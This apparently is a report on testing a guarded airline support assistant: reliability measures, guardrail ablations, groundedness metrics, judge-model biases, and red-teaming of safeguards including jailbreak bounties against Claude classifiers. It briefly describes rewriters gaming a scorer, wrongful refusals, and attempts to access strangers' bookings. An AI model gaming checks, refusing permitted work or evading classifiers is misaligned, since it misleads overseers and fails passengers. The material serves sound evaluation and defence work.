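Testers also need to know whether the rewritten answers are better. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested a repair tool that their own company makes. A scoring program rated 4,276 answers by four language models on a scale of 0 to 10, based on eight qualities such as safety, privacy and transparency. The 426 answers that scored below 7 went through three kinds of repair, each with at most three rounds. A language model also rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the average before repair was 4.70.

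| Kind of repair | Answers that reached the threshold | Usefulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Try again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| The same model rewrites, using the scorer's feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| A separate safety-trained model rewrites, using the feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

When the separate model repaired the answers, they almost always reached the threshold but became 22 percent less useful on average. When the original model rewrote them, they remained as useful as before, but 169 were still below the threshold. Of these, 21 were worse than before the repair, about 5 percent of all 426 answers.

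The 96.9 percent figure is probably inflated, because the same scoring system guided the rewriting and judged the result. A rewriter can learn to raise the score without improving the text for the reader. The case for elaborate repair is also weak for an assistant like the airline's, because only 22 customer-support answers scored below 7 and trying again fixed 21 of them.

The airline can limit the damage by keeping the best-scoring version instead of the last one. It should also check the dates and amounts in the repaired answer against the records, because a repaired answer can be more polite and still have the wrong deadline.

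### Why one successful run is not enough

Suppose the assistant handles a refund correctly 90 percent of the time, and eight passengers make the same request. If the runs are independent, the chance that all eight get the right result is

0.9⁸ = 0.43, or 43 percent.

In benchmarks, pass^k is the probability that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that raising the single-run success rate to the power *k* gives this probability only if the runs are independent. The calculation is also wrong when the rate is an average over tasks of different difficulty. If runs are independent, an assistant that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task succeeds in all of eight runs on 43 percent of tasks. An assistant that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average, but it succeeds in all eight runs on 90 percent of tasks.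 The airline would much prefer the second assistant, because it could send the tenth kind of task to its staff.

Testers can estimate pass^k from a larger number of runs. If a task succeeded *c* times in *n* runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. With 9 successes it would be 20 percent, and with 10 it would be 100 percent. Ten runs are therefore far too few to judge one task this way, although the average over hundreds of tasks can still be informative.

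Several recent benchmarks report both measures. Besides those already described, *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests agents on software incidents, and *GRADUS* (2026) gives repeated-run results for τ²-bench.

| Benchmark | Model | One run succeeds | All runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| Li and colleagues' business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) |
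| *BizAgentBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% (3 runs) |
| *Incident-Arena* | GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 32.8% (5 runs) |
| *Incident-Arena* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 26.7% (5 runs) |
| *𝜏-knowledge* | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 runs) |
| τ²-bench, from *GRADUS* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (3 runs) |

On Li and colleagues' tasks, Kimi-K3 is 9 points behind Claude Opus 5 when measured on a single run and 30 points behind when a model must succeed in all 20 runs. If the tasks had all been equally hard for Opus 5, it would have completed only 0.03 percent of them in all 20 runs. It actually completed 47.5 percent, so its failures were concentrated in the remaining tasks.

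Which model is better can depend on whether a test counts the tasks a model completes in every run or in at least one. On the programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9, but Opus earned full marks in at least one run on 47 tasks and Astra on 36. A programmer can try five times and keep the best result, but an airline whose model issues refunds can't, so it should give more weight to success in every run.

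Models commonly pass a task on some runs and fail it on others. *Divergent Paths* tested three models on 200 selected customer-service tasks, running each task 50 times. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 of the tasks had both successes and failures, so a single pass on one of these tasks might have been luck.

Repeating a task in the same words misses much of what passengers do. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each task in five ways, and sensitivity to the rewording varied a lot between models. *XYEval* (2026) tested five models on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. They succeeded 84 to 90 percent of the time, but only 42 to 64 percent when the simulated customer made a misleading suggestion. Real passengers often suggest the wrong solution in good faith, so the airline should include such cases in its ordinary tests. If it can run only a limited number of repetitions, it should use them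 on tasks that move money, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation that Rabanser and colleagues found in customer service.

### Load, delay and cost

A load test sends the system many requests at once. For an airline's assistant, the worst case might be a snowstorm that cancels 200 flights and brings ten times the usual traffic. The filter may reach its limit before the model does, and if it fails open (lets messages through unchecked), the assistant will give unfiltered answers when it is busiest. Testers should therefore count skipped checks as well as errors.

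Average delay is a poor measure because it hides slow answers. If 94 of 100 answers take 2 seconds and 6 take 20 seconds, the average is 3.1 seconds. The p95 latency, the response time that 95 percent of requests don't exceed, is 20 seconds. If slow answers occur independently, a conversation with six answers has a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of including at least one slower than the p95.

Safeguards can delay the slowest requests much more than the typical one. On Xu's Windows computer, the full version's median delay was 91 milliseconds longer than the simplest version's, but its 95th-percentile delay was 1.32 seconds longer. The full version also completed only about a seventh as many actions per second. The computer was writing to an external USB drive, so the figures would differ on a production server, but the airline should measure both the median and the 95th percentile before it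 adds similar safeguards.

The cost per completed task is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. An assistant that costs $0.12 per conversation and completes 60 percent of tasks costs $0.20 per completed task. One that costs $0.15 and completes 90 percent costs about $0.17. If an employee has to finish each failed task at a cost of $5, the average conversation costs $2.12 with the first assistant and $0.65 with the second. The count of completed tasks should come from the checks on records and steps, or the double refund will count as a success. An agent with a low price per call can also be expensive to run if it makes more calls than it needs. In *BizAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made an average of 191 tool calls per run, about 70 percent more than the reference solutions needed.

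### Switching each guardrail on and off

To find out what a guardrail contributes, the airline can run the same tasks on its test copy with the guardrail on and off, leaving everything else unchanged. It needs legitimate requests, to count the tasks that the guardrail prevents, and requests that the assistant should refuse, to count the wrong actions it stops. Here are invented results:

| Configuration | Legitimate tasks completed, of 1,000 | Wrong actions, of 200 requests |
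|---|---|---|
| All guardrails on | 860 | 2 |
| Input filter off | 885 | 5 |
| Refund check off | 862 | 31 |
| Output check off | 868 | 2 |
| All off | 895 | 64 |

The refund check prevents 29 wrong actions but also stops 2 tasks from being completed. The input filter prevents 3 wrong actions and stops 25 tasks, so the airline might raise its threshold. The output check has no apparent benefit in this table, which doesn't count the wrong answers that the check is mainly meant to catch.

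Removing each guardrail separately adds wrong actions that sum to 32 across the three tests, while removing all three together adds 62. Guardrails often catch the same errors, so an airline that removed two because each looked unimportant alone could get more wrong actions than it expected. Three guardrails have only eight on-and-off combinations, so the airline can test them all.

Verma and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 400 tool-use scenarios and four models. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out 10.6 percent of unsafe actions. This fell to 8.1 percent with a check on the agent's text, 7.7 percent with a check on each proposed tool call, and 7.1 percent when the agent could also revise its plan after a blocked call. The completion rate for legitimate tasks hardly changed. The paper gives that rate as about 70 percent in one place and between 34 and 38 percent in another,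 so the finding that it hardly changed is more credible than either figure.

The average differences among the guarded versions across the four models could be due to chance, but the results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out fewer unsafe actions with the text check than with the tool-call check (2.4 against 6.8 percent), while GPT-5.2 carried out more with the text check (7.2 against 5.2 percent). The airline would therefore have to repeat the comparison if it changed its target model.

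A comparison of a system with and without a feature is easy to interpret only if nothing else changes. One of Xu's comparisons removed four related features together, so its results don't show which of them mattered. Another showed that just refusing actions without valid authorisation was enough to stop all 100 unauthorised actions, as the full version did. This simpler safeguard ran about as fast as no safeguard.

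The testers should also record attempts that a guardrail blocks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting attempted and blocked prohibited actions alongside task success. If the assistant tries to open strangers' bookings 40 times in 1,000 runs and the booking tool refuses every time, no passenger's privacy is violated, but the airline learns that it is relying entirely on the booking tool to prevent this.

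## Tests of answer quality and of the graders

Software can compare a refund with the payment ledger, but a passenger's question can have many acceptable answers. Suppose she asks, "My flight left five hours late. Can I claim for dinner, and how long do I have?" The policy allows her up to $100 for the meal, if she claims within 21 days. Testers usually grade the answer on several criteria, because it can meet one and fail another:

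| Criterion | What the grader asks | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the statements true? | "Yes, up to $100, within 60 days." |
| Completeness | Does it cover everything she asked? | "Yes, up to $100." |
| Groundedness | Do the supplied documents support it? | "Yes, up to $100, within 21 days. We pay most claims in a week." |
| Relevance | Does it address her question? | An accurate summary of the baggage rules |
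| Willingness to answer | Does it answer a question within its mandate? | "I'm sorry, I can't advise on claims." |

The answer in the bottom row is a wrongful refusal. To count wrongful refusals, testers need a list of the subjects the assistant should handle. They should report them next to unsupported claims, since an assistant that refused every question would never make an unsupported claim.

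### Errors in the search and errors in the answer

Answering the passenger's question requires two passages from the policy documents, one on the meal allowance and one on the deadline. Suppose the search returns five passages, including the one on the allowance but not the one on the deadline. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, measures retrieval separately from groundedness, which it calls faithfulness. Context recall is the share of the necessary information that the search found, here one passage of two. Context precision is the share of the retrieved passages that are relevant, here one of five.

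Suppose the search misses a passage needed to answer a question about a deadline. If the assistant says that it can't find the deadline, the model has responded correctly and the engineers should fix the search. If it invents a deadline of 60 days, both the search and the model have failed. If the search returned both passages needed and the answer still says 60 days, the error is in generation. Testers can also give the model the two correct passages by hand, and if it still gets the deadline wrong, improving the search won't fix the error.

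A good groundedness score is weak evidence that the search worked well. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five search methods on 250 medical questions, with the same model writing the answers. Context recall ranged from 0.775 to 0.887 and context precision from 0.671 to 0.852, but faithfulness, which measures groundedness, stayed between 0.893 and 0.902.

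### "Supported" and "not contradicted"

Tools that measure groundedness split an answer into claims and count the acceptable ones, but their criteria differ. The formula in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* counts claims that the documents support. By default, the testing tool DeepEval counts every claim that the documents don't contradict.

An assistant might answer, "You can claim up to $100. You have 21 days. We pay most claims in a week." If the documents support the first two statements but don't mention payment times, the answer scores 67 percent on a measure of supported statements and 100 percent on a measure of statements not contradicted. If the search returned nothing, the same answer would score 0 percent on the first measure and 100 percent on the second.

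Bal and Puhan observed this effect with DeepEval. When the model had no documents, its faithfulness score rose to 0.978, while the relevance of its answers fell from at least 0.658 to 0.287. If an airline monitored only this kind of groundedness, its score could improve when its search index broke. To find out what a tool measures, the airline can add an invented but harmless sentence to a good answer and check whether the score drops.

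A measure of support can also wrongly penalise an honest admission of missing information. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored 20 answers with RAGAS, a common tool of this type. None got full marks, not even the five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, because RAGAS also counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

Mohammadi's own method grades each part of an answer separately. Two models received three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admission, often with documents that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the parts the documents didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 percent. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the documents and to say what was missing cut these rates to 0 and 6 percent. However, Llama then failed to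 answer 7 percent of the parts the documents did cover. Most of the remaining faults were overstatements, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement for every programme. This is a pilot with 30 cases, all by one author, but the airline could easily copy the method.

### Rules, reference answers, people and judge models

An exact rule can check that the answer contains "21 days" and no other deadline, but it would fail an answer that said "three weeks". A reference answer, which an expert writes in advance, lets a grader accept both wordings. Somebody has to update the reference answer whenever the policy changes, or the grader will mark correct answers wrong.

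Human graders can notice problems that no rule anticipates, such as a cheerful reply to a bereaved passenger. They are also slow, expensive and less consistent than one might expect. For Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, two language researchers compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on 66.5 percent of them. Since two people who guessed would also agree sometimes, researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

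κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.48.

A judge model reads the question, the answer, the documents and the grading criteria, and returns a verdict. It can grade thousands of answers overnight and handle different wordings, but its verdicts can be systematically wrong. The airline will probably want rules for amounts and dates, a judge model for most other things, and people to check the judge model.

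### People change their criteria as they grade

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that participants revised their grading criteria to fit the outputs they saw, which it calls criteria drift. For example, an expert may begin with the rule "The answer must state the deadline", read 30 answers, and decide that an answer with the right date but no warning about receipts is worse than one with no date. A new model produces different outputs, so the experts may have to rethink their criteria and grade again.

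The revised criteria aren't necessarily better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether graders are discovering what matters or only reacting to quirks in the answers they happened to see. The paper presents this as a greater risk for experts, who can drift away from sound professional criteria, than for lay users, who may need to see outputs to know what they want. The airline could have its experts write criteria before they read any answers, revise them once on a trial batch, then grade everything from the beginning under the final version.

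### What studies of judge models have found

How well judge models agree with people depends on the task. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on four collections of human verdicts, and no judge was best on all four. On one collection of general questions, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.75, well below the 0.92 of human annotators. On a collection of technical-support answers, it reached 0.62, slightly above the human 0.56.

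High agreement can hide a judge's inability to find bad answers. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 5 of 100 statements as unsupported, but not the same ones. They agree on 90 percent of the statements, yet kappa is −0.05. *ragR* (2026), which presents grading software, reports a similar result on a measure where nearly all statements were supported. The software's raw agreement with two annotators was high, but kappa was between −0.01 and 0.30 in three experiments, because the software and the annotators seldom picked out the same unsupported statements.

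**Position.** When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models released in 2024, and 55.4 percent of the verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half of its verdicts, so many of these verdicts depended on the order. Yang and colleagues found lower rates in newer models, ranging from 32 percent for the smallest down to 12 to 15 percent for the MiniMax models. An airline that compares two versions of its assistant should therefore show the judge each pair in both orders.

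**Length.** Yang and colleagues also padded answers with harmless filler. Their measure of bias towards the longer answer fell from 0.55 for the smallest judge to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so even the stronger judges showed some bias.

**Related models.** Judges often favour answers from their own model family. To separate this preference from real differences in quality, Awuni and colleagues compared the support each family's answers received from that family's own judge with the support the same answers received from the other three judges. The family's own judge gave 6.7 percentage points more support on average. Familiarity may explain much of the gap, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token.

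Precise criteria don't stop language models from favoring their own answers when they act as judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program can verify, such as "no commas". Some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass an answer that broke such a rule if they had written it themselves. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

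Judges don't always favour answers from their own or related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured related models but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference when judges graded answers extracted from a passage, perhaps because such answers leave little room for style. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and found them modestly more lenient towards related models.

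In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 items per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between good and bad models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

Changing the judge has a larger effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 2,377 student essays. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated similarly with human scores. All five model version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores, one by 133 points. An airline that requires an average grade of 7 out of 10 could therefore pass or fail the same assistant depending on the judge's version.

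Asking the same judge several times makes its grades more stable, but Sunkavalli found that it doesn't make them more accurate. In tests by Yang and colleagues, taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised a small judge's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, because the judge usually repeated its mistakes.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the airline knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the overall result. Suppose experts find that the judge flags 80 percent of bad answers and 5 percent of good ones. On 1,000 new answers, it reports that 10 percent are bad. If the true share is π, the flags come from both groups:

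0.10 = 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π), so

π = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 6.7 percent.

Of the judge's 100 flags, about 53 are correct and 47 are false alarms. For a reported share *p*, a recall *r* and a false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

π = (p − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. For the airline's judge, the uncorrected figure is too high when fewer than 20 percent of answers are bad and too low when more are.

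The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the experts measured the judge's error rates on a limited sample. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·f(1 − f)/m_good + π²·r(1 − r)/m_bad ] / (r − f)².

Here *n* is the number of new answers, and *m_good* and *m_bad* are the numbers of good and bad answers that the experts labelled. With 200 good and 50 bad labelled answers, the approximate 95 percent interval runs from 2.1 to 11.3 percent. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate. Labelling another 800 good answers would narrow the interval to between 3.5 and 9.8 percent, while labelling more bad ones would hardly change it.

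### When the correction fails

The formula divides by *r* − *f*, so it magnifies errors more when the judge is weak. If a judge flags 30 percent of bad answers and 20 percent of good ones, an error of one percentage point in the reported share moves the estimate by ten points. If it flags both at the same rate, its verdicts contain no information and the formula has no solution. The formula can also give an impossible result, such as the −2.7 percent it would have given if the airline's judge had reported 3 percent. A negative estimate could come from chance or from a false positive rate that doesn't fit the new answers.

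The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs, and it lists this assumption among its limitations. Lee and colleagues show that the method still works if the proportion of bad answers changes, as long as the error rates stay constant.

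A judge's error rates often change when the model that writes the answers changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the equivalent of *r* − *f* was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

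The airline could make this mistake with a new version of its assistant that writes longer answers. If the judge now flags 8 percent of good answers instead of 5, and flags 10 percent of all answers, only 2.8 percent are bad. With the old rates, the airline would calculate 6.7 percent and might reject an improvement.

Even when the correction works, it gives only the number of bad answers and doesn't identify them. It also relies on the experts' labels being right, so it can't correct the experts' mistakes.

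### How to validate a judge

The airline can begin with a few hundred of its assistant's answers, which experts grade without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 6.7 percent of answers are bad, a random sample of 200 will contain about 13 bad ones, too few to measure the judge's recall well. The testers can add more bad answers from complaints and earlier test failures. Invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the judge look better than it is.

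They should then compare the verdicts on each criterion separately, because an airline with only an overall agreement figure wouldn't know which verdicts to distrust. Mohammadi and a judge model agreed on 28 of 30 verdicts. After Mohammadi added a category for answers that were correct but added an unsupported claim, the two agreed on 18 of 30 in a new sample, and 5 of the 12 disagreements were Mohammadi's own errors. Clearer rules raised agreement to 20 of 30 in another sample. Both could easily tell whether a part had an answer, but had trouble telling whether the answer overstated the documents.

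Testers usually adjust the judge's instructions until its verdicts resemble the experts'. They therefore need to test the judge on a held-out set, a second set of labelled answers that they haven't used for these adjustments.

The airline should repeat the validation whenever it changes the judge, the criteria or the target model. When Mohammadi replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 5.5 as judge, the measured rate of added claims in one set of answers rose from 2 to 17 percent, although the answers had not changed. In another comparison, one model's 10-point lead over the other disappeared. Regrading a small fixed set of answers can provide an early warning between full validations. Sunkavalli found that regrading the same 20 essays would have detected four of the five version shifts, while the smallest shift required about 100.

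The test software can introduce errors too. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. It didn't record when this happened, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the result was real. The airline should store every raw verdict and count the unreadable ones separately.

### When one model family writes, guards and grades

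If the assistant, its output check and its judge all come from one company, they may share misunderstandings. Suppose the policy says that passengers must claim "within 21 days of travel", and the assistant counts the 21 days from the booking date. If the output check and the judge misread the rule in the same way, the check lets the answer through and the judge gives it full marks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answers themselves. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's provider.

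Suppose the assistant writes 100 wrong answers, and the output check and the judge would each miss 20 of them, including the same 15 because of a shared misreading. The judge then catches only about 5 of the 20 wrong answers that pass the output check, so its recall on the answers passengers receive is about 25 percent instead of 80. The airline therefore has to measure the judge's error rates on answers that have passed the guardrails, or its correction for the judge's errors will make the assistant look much better than it is.

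Choosing a judge from another company may reduce the preference for related models, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known verdicts. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the design effect described earlier, the three judges were worth

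3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges.

Ten judges built from five small open models had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Combining six frontier models with five small ones raised that to 3.8. More independence didn't always mean more accuracy, though. The majority vote of the three frontier judges was right on 93.3 percent of the pairs, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed group.

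Adding judges is therefore a poor substitute for a check that doesn't depend on a language model's reading of the policy. A rule that calculates the claim deadline from the travel date in the booking record would catch the error about the 21 days even if every judge agreed with the assistant.

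## Adversarial tests of the guarded system

So far the airline has tried its assistant on passengers who want it to work. Other people will try to make it pay them or show them a stranger's booking, and when one approach fails they will try another. The airline can red-team its test copy, which means having people or programs deliberately try to make it fail.

### Designing the test

"Our testers couldn't break it" tells the airline little unless it knows what they were trying to do and what resources they had. It should settle these points before anyone starts:

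| Choice | The airline's test |
|---|---|
| Harm | The assistant pays refunds to people who aren't entitled to them |
| Attacker | A customer with a real booking and no contacts inside the airline |
| Access | The public chat window, and everything the airline has published about the assistant |
| Skill | People who have already broken similar assistants |
| Time | 20 testers with 40 hours each |
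| Success | One method produces a wrong refund in the test ledger for at least three of ten bookings |
| Stopping rule | The test ends after 800 hours, however many methods the testers have found |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning a usage rule into a requirement for the safeguards. For the airline, "Passengers may not claim refunds for flights that were on time" becomes "The safeguards must prevent passengers from obtaining refunds for flights that were on time". The institute also suggests naming the attackers that the requirement covers, since a control that stops an opportunist may not stop an organised gang. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence about them, partly from outsiders, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

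*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes an adversarial test for a hypothetical developer. The assumed attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The testers should be better at evading safeguards than this attacker, and at least as well funded and informed. If the developer plans to describe its safeguards publicly at release, the testers need that description beforehand. They may also attempt the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular information in a particular order. These conditions make the task easier for the testers than for the attacker, so the time the testers take is a cautious estimate of the time an attacker would need.

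Testers also need a reason to try hard. Employees who own shares in the developer could lose money if their findings delay a release, and any tester may lose interest after weeks without success. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for results, dropping those who do much worse than the rest, and paying members of the public only for successful attacks.

The success criterion should measure what the attacker gains. An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate, as Cunningham and colleagues found with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly when the researchers asked the questions normally, but only 32.3 and 49 percent when they put them in the form of two known attacks. Clymer and colleagues therefore grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is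 as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on the capability gained, the range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer scores 0 for capability gain. The forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the draft.

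The airline should set the stopping rule in advance, because people are tempted to stop when the result looks good. If it ended the test at the first successful attack, it would know about one weakness but not how many others there were. If it repaired the assistant after 300 hours, the remaining 500 hours would test a different system, so the airline should report those results separately.

### From testing time to an estimate of risk

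In AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute explains how a developer can use the testers' results to estimate risk. The model, from Clymer and colleagues, assumes that safeguards delay attackers without otherwise changing what they do. If an attacker needs *t* hours of ordinary work and *E* further hours to evade the safeguards, then

chance of success with safeguards after t + E hours = chance of success without safeguards after t hours.

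Suppose that cheating an unguarded version of the airline's assistant takes two hours, and that evading its guardrails takes testers 30 hours more. If 200 people a year would spend two hours but only 10 would spend 32, the guardrails deter 190 people. At $2,000 per successful fraud, the expected annual loss falls from $400,000 to $20,000. But if 50 people would spend 32 hours, the loss falls only to $100,000. The testers can measure the extra 30 hours, but they have to guess how many people would persist that long. Clymer and colleagues call their own version of this calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

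Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts.

### With safeguards off and as released

A developer needs to know both what its model could do for an attacker who got past every safeguard and how hard the safeguards are to get past. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats these questions separately. The two are the same model, but Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available directly only to vetted users. Anthropic used Mythos to assess the model's overall risk. It judged that the model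 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For Fable, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Better classifiers on Fable would not change the judgement about weapons, which concerns what the model can do without them.

A capability test run with the safeguards on can badly underestimate a model's ability, because every task a classifier blocks counts as a failure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the safeguards on Opus 5.5 when it tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent of them, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent.

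The same article reports that in early use, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. The drop can't confirm equal robustness, because a classifier blocks fewer requests if it raises fewer false alarms or if it misses more attacks. Only an adversarial test of the released system can distinguish these causes.

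Removing one layer at a time can reveal a fault that the complete system hides. In October and November 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra: one as released, one with the external biological classifiers off, and one with no biological safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions with full safeguards always refused a set of requests for help with evading screening. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused them, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. Testing only the released system would have missed that one of its two layers was hardly working. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

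The airline can have the red team repeat its attacks with the airline's own filters switched off, as in the functional tests, but it can't remove the safety training from a model it rents.

### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues offered members of the public up to $25,000, later $35,000, for breaking Claude's weapons classifiers. Participants had to find a single approach that worked on eight questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of key information, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards. An approach that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

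| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Probe with escalation to an ensemble | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older design. This could easily be chance. It received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems, or 24.5 percent. If both had the same true rate, about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities would fall to it on average, and the probability of two or fewer would be

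Σ C(15, k) · 0.245^k · 0.755^(15 − k), for k = 0 to 2, ≈ 0.25.

Even this calculation overstates how reliable the comparison is, because it treats queries as independent trials. A tester may send thousands of variations on one idea, and one talented person can account for several findings.

The final system has the lowest measured rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. The 95 percent upper bound for one failure in *n* trials is about 4.7/*n*, which here is one vulnerability in 42,000 queries. That is worse than the older design's measured rate of one in 53,000. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. A gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 4.5 percent of the time. This is modest evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, and it is weaker than it looks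 because the systems were grouped after the results were known.

Anthropic also changed the guarded model and the terms of the test between campaigns. The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. For the cascade and the final system, the company replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their grading criteria, and moved more of the reward to attacks that worked on many questions. Some of these changes probably helped the testers, while others may have discouraged them from submitting weaker attacks. Cunningham and colleagues think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 made little difference, because earlier work had found that the classifiers mattered most.

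The number of queries also depends partly on the classifiers. The researchers counted only queries from users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier puts more users above that limit, which adds queries to the total and lowers the measured rate of vulnerabilities.

Testing times are also hard to compare. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one successful attack took 30 hours. The paper notes that the quickest successful attack on every other system took less time. However, the quickest of 13 attacks on one system will usually take less time than a single attack on another, even if the two systems are equally strong. The only attack on the exchange classifier that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours.

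No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that worked universally against the cascade, but the paper reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The participants' failure to find such an attack was therefore poor evidence that none existed. The paper reports no separate expert result for the final system.

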